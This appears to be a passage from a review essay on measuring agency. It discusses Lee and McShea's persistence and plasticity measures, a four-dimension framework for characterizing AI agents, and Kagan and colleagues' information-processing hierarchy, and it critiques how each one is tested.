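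Tests of human ability offer some evidence that extra numbers can improve predictions. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes g as one of the best predictors of success at school and work, but argues that more specific abilities still predict these outcomes after researchers remove g from the scores. Proposed profiles of agency should similarly have to show that their separate scores predict outcomes after the overall score is accounted for.

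### Persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure two features that philosophers have long associated with goals. Persistence is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the ability to find the goal from different starting points. (Abel and colleagues use the same word for how much an agent's observations affect its actions.)

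Like MEG, persistence compares behaviour with chance:

persistence = (share of moves toward the goal − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance).

It is 0 for random movement and 1 for something that always moves toward the goal. Plasticity is 1/S, where S is how much longer the path gets, on average, for each extra unit of starting distance. Something that always goes straight to the goal has a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

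Lee and McShea applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming toward a chemical that attracts them, and to a person using one fingertip to search for a heat source under a metal plate. The person made 40 searches, moving along a grid.

| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | About 0.04 over most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the goal line |
| Person | 0.08 to 0.47 at most distances | 0.18 |

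A persistence of 0.04 means about 52 per cent of the bacteria's moves were toward the chemical. When the person was between one and two grid steps from the heat source, 65 per cent of their moves were toward it. The percentage expected by chance was 38, so the persistence was 0.44.

The bacteria scored lower on persistence and higher on plasticity. Lee and McShea conclude that the two are partly independent, so goal-directedness has at least two components. They support this with a thought experiment about two people moving toward a goal. One keeps the goal in mind but zigzags, so nearly every move brings them slightly closer and the path is very long. This person has high persistence and low plasticity. The other has low persistence and high plasticity, mostly shuffling about at random with occasional bursts straight toward the goal.

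The thought experiment shows that the two measures can differ, but the measurements are weaker evidence of this. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the bacteria with the person because the experiments were so different, and those differences could also explain why the two scores came out in opposite orders. For example, the researchers recorded the bacteria's positions every half-second. If a bacterium's moves were equally long and independent, with 52 per cent toward the goal, then checking only every hundredth position would show progress about 65 per cent of the time. Its persistence would rise from 0.04 to about 0.3 without any change in its behaviour.

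In the simplest case, the two measures are equal. Suppose something moves along a line in equal steps, and 75 per cent of them are toward the goal. Its persistence is 0.5. On average it gets one step closer for every two steps it takes, so its plasticity, calculated from average path lengths, is also 0.5. By this reasoning, bacteria with a persistence of 0.04 should have a plasticity of about 0.04, not 0.71.

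Real bacteria don't take equal steps, which could account for some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from how the paths were selected. The plasticity calculation used only the bacteria that reached the goal line during the recording, and those on long, winding paths were less likely to reach it in time. Lee and McShea acknowledge that short paths were more likely to be included, but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the result. That seems too optimistic, especially for bacteria that started far from the line.

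A better test would be to measure both scores for many organisms in the same setting and see how closely they correlate. Researchers could then check whether the two scores together predict something, such as how much food an organism finds, better than either does alone. Lee and McShea suggest comparative studies of this kind, but their two demonstrations don't include one.

### Four dimensions of AI agents

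Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. These terms mean, roughly, how far an agent acts without human involvement, how much it can affect its environment, how complicated its goals can be, and how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

At least some of the framework's four dimensions can vary separately. A company that requires a person to approve every action lowers an agent's autonomy without changing the range of tasks it can handle. A chess program can be very effective at chess but have almost no generality. Goal complexity and generality, however, may well rise together as models improve, as benchmark scores do. The framework classifies agents but includes no test of how strongly the dimensions correlate, or whether they predict accidents or usefulness better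 than a general capability score.

Besides helping with prediction, separate scores can help people decide how to make a system safer. Suppose a regulator thinks an agent is too dangerous to operate alone. The regulator can't tell from a combined score of 7 out of 10 what to change, but a high autonomy score suggests requiring human approval. This is a good reason to use a profile even if the four scores turn out to be strongly correlated.

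### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system handles information instead of how well it performs. They divide systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems also have an internal state, so their response depends on past inputs, but the rule for responding stays the same.
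- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own activity.

They propose that only Class III systems can have agency, though belonging to this class isn't enough to establish it.

To illustrate the classes, Kagan and colleagues simulated a thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs) and a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity. They plotted each device's output against a repeating input. The switch responded immediately and showed no memory of earlier inputs. The ordinary memristor's output depended on earlier inputs, so its plot formed a loop, which stayed the same with each repetition. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted as its sensitivity changed.

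Each class in the hierarchy includes the abilities of the ones below it, so memory and adaptation are not independent. The classes form a single order with three levels, which is closer to a coarse scalar than to a profile. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy could help predict what a system might do, but their simulations don't test this.

The boundaries between the classes are also less clear than they look. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers generally use both names for a controller that switches fully on or fully off. The difference may be whether the thermostat stays in its last state, on or off, while the temperature is between two thresholds.

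Whether a system is in Class II or Class III depends on how we describe it. The heater that increased its gain k whenever there was an error is in Class III if k is part of its rule, because the rule then changes. But we could equally count k as part of the heater's internal state, like the furnace setting. The heater would then be in Class II, because the rule for updating both numbers never changes. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency could then not be an objective feature of a system. Their own classification seems to have the same problem unless they add a principle for separating rules from states.

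A higher class doesn't imply better control, either. The integral controller with a fixed k of 0.5 belongs to Class II, since it remembers its furnace setting and always updates it the same way. It kept working in the room where the self-adjusting heater eventually became unstable.
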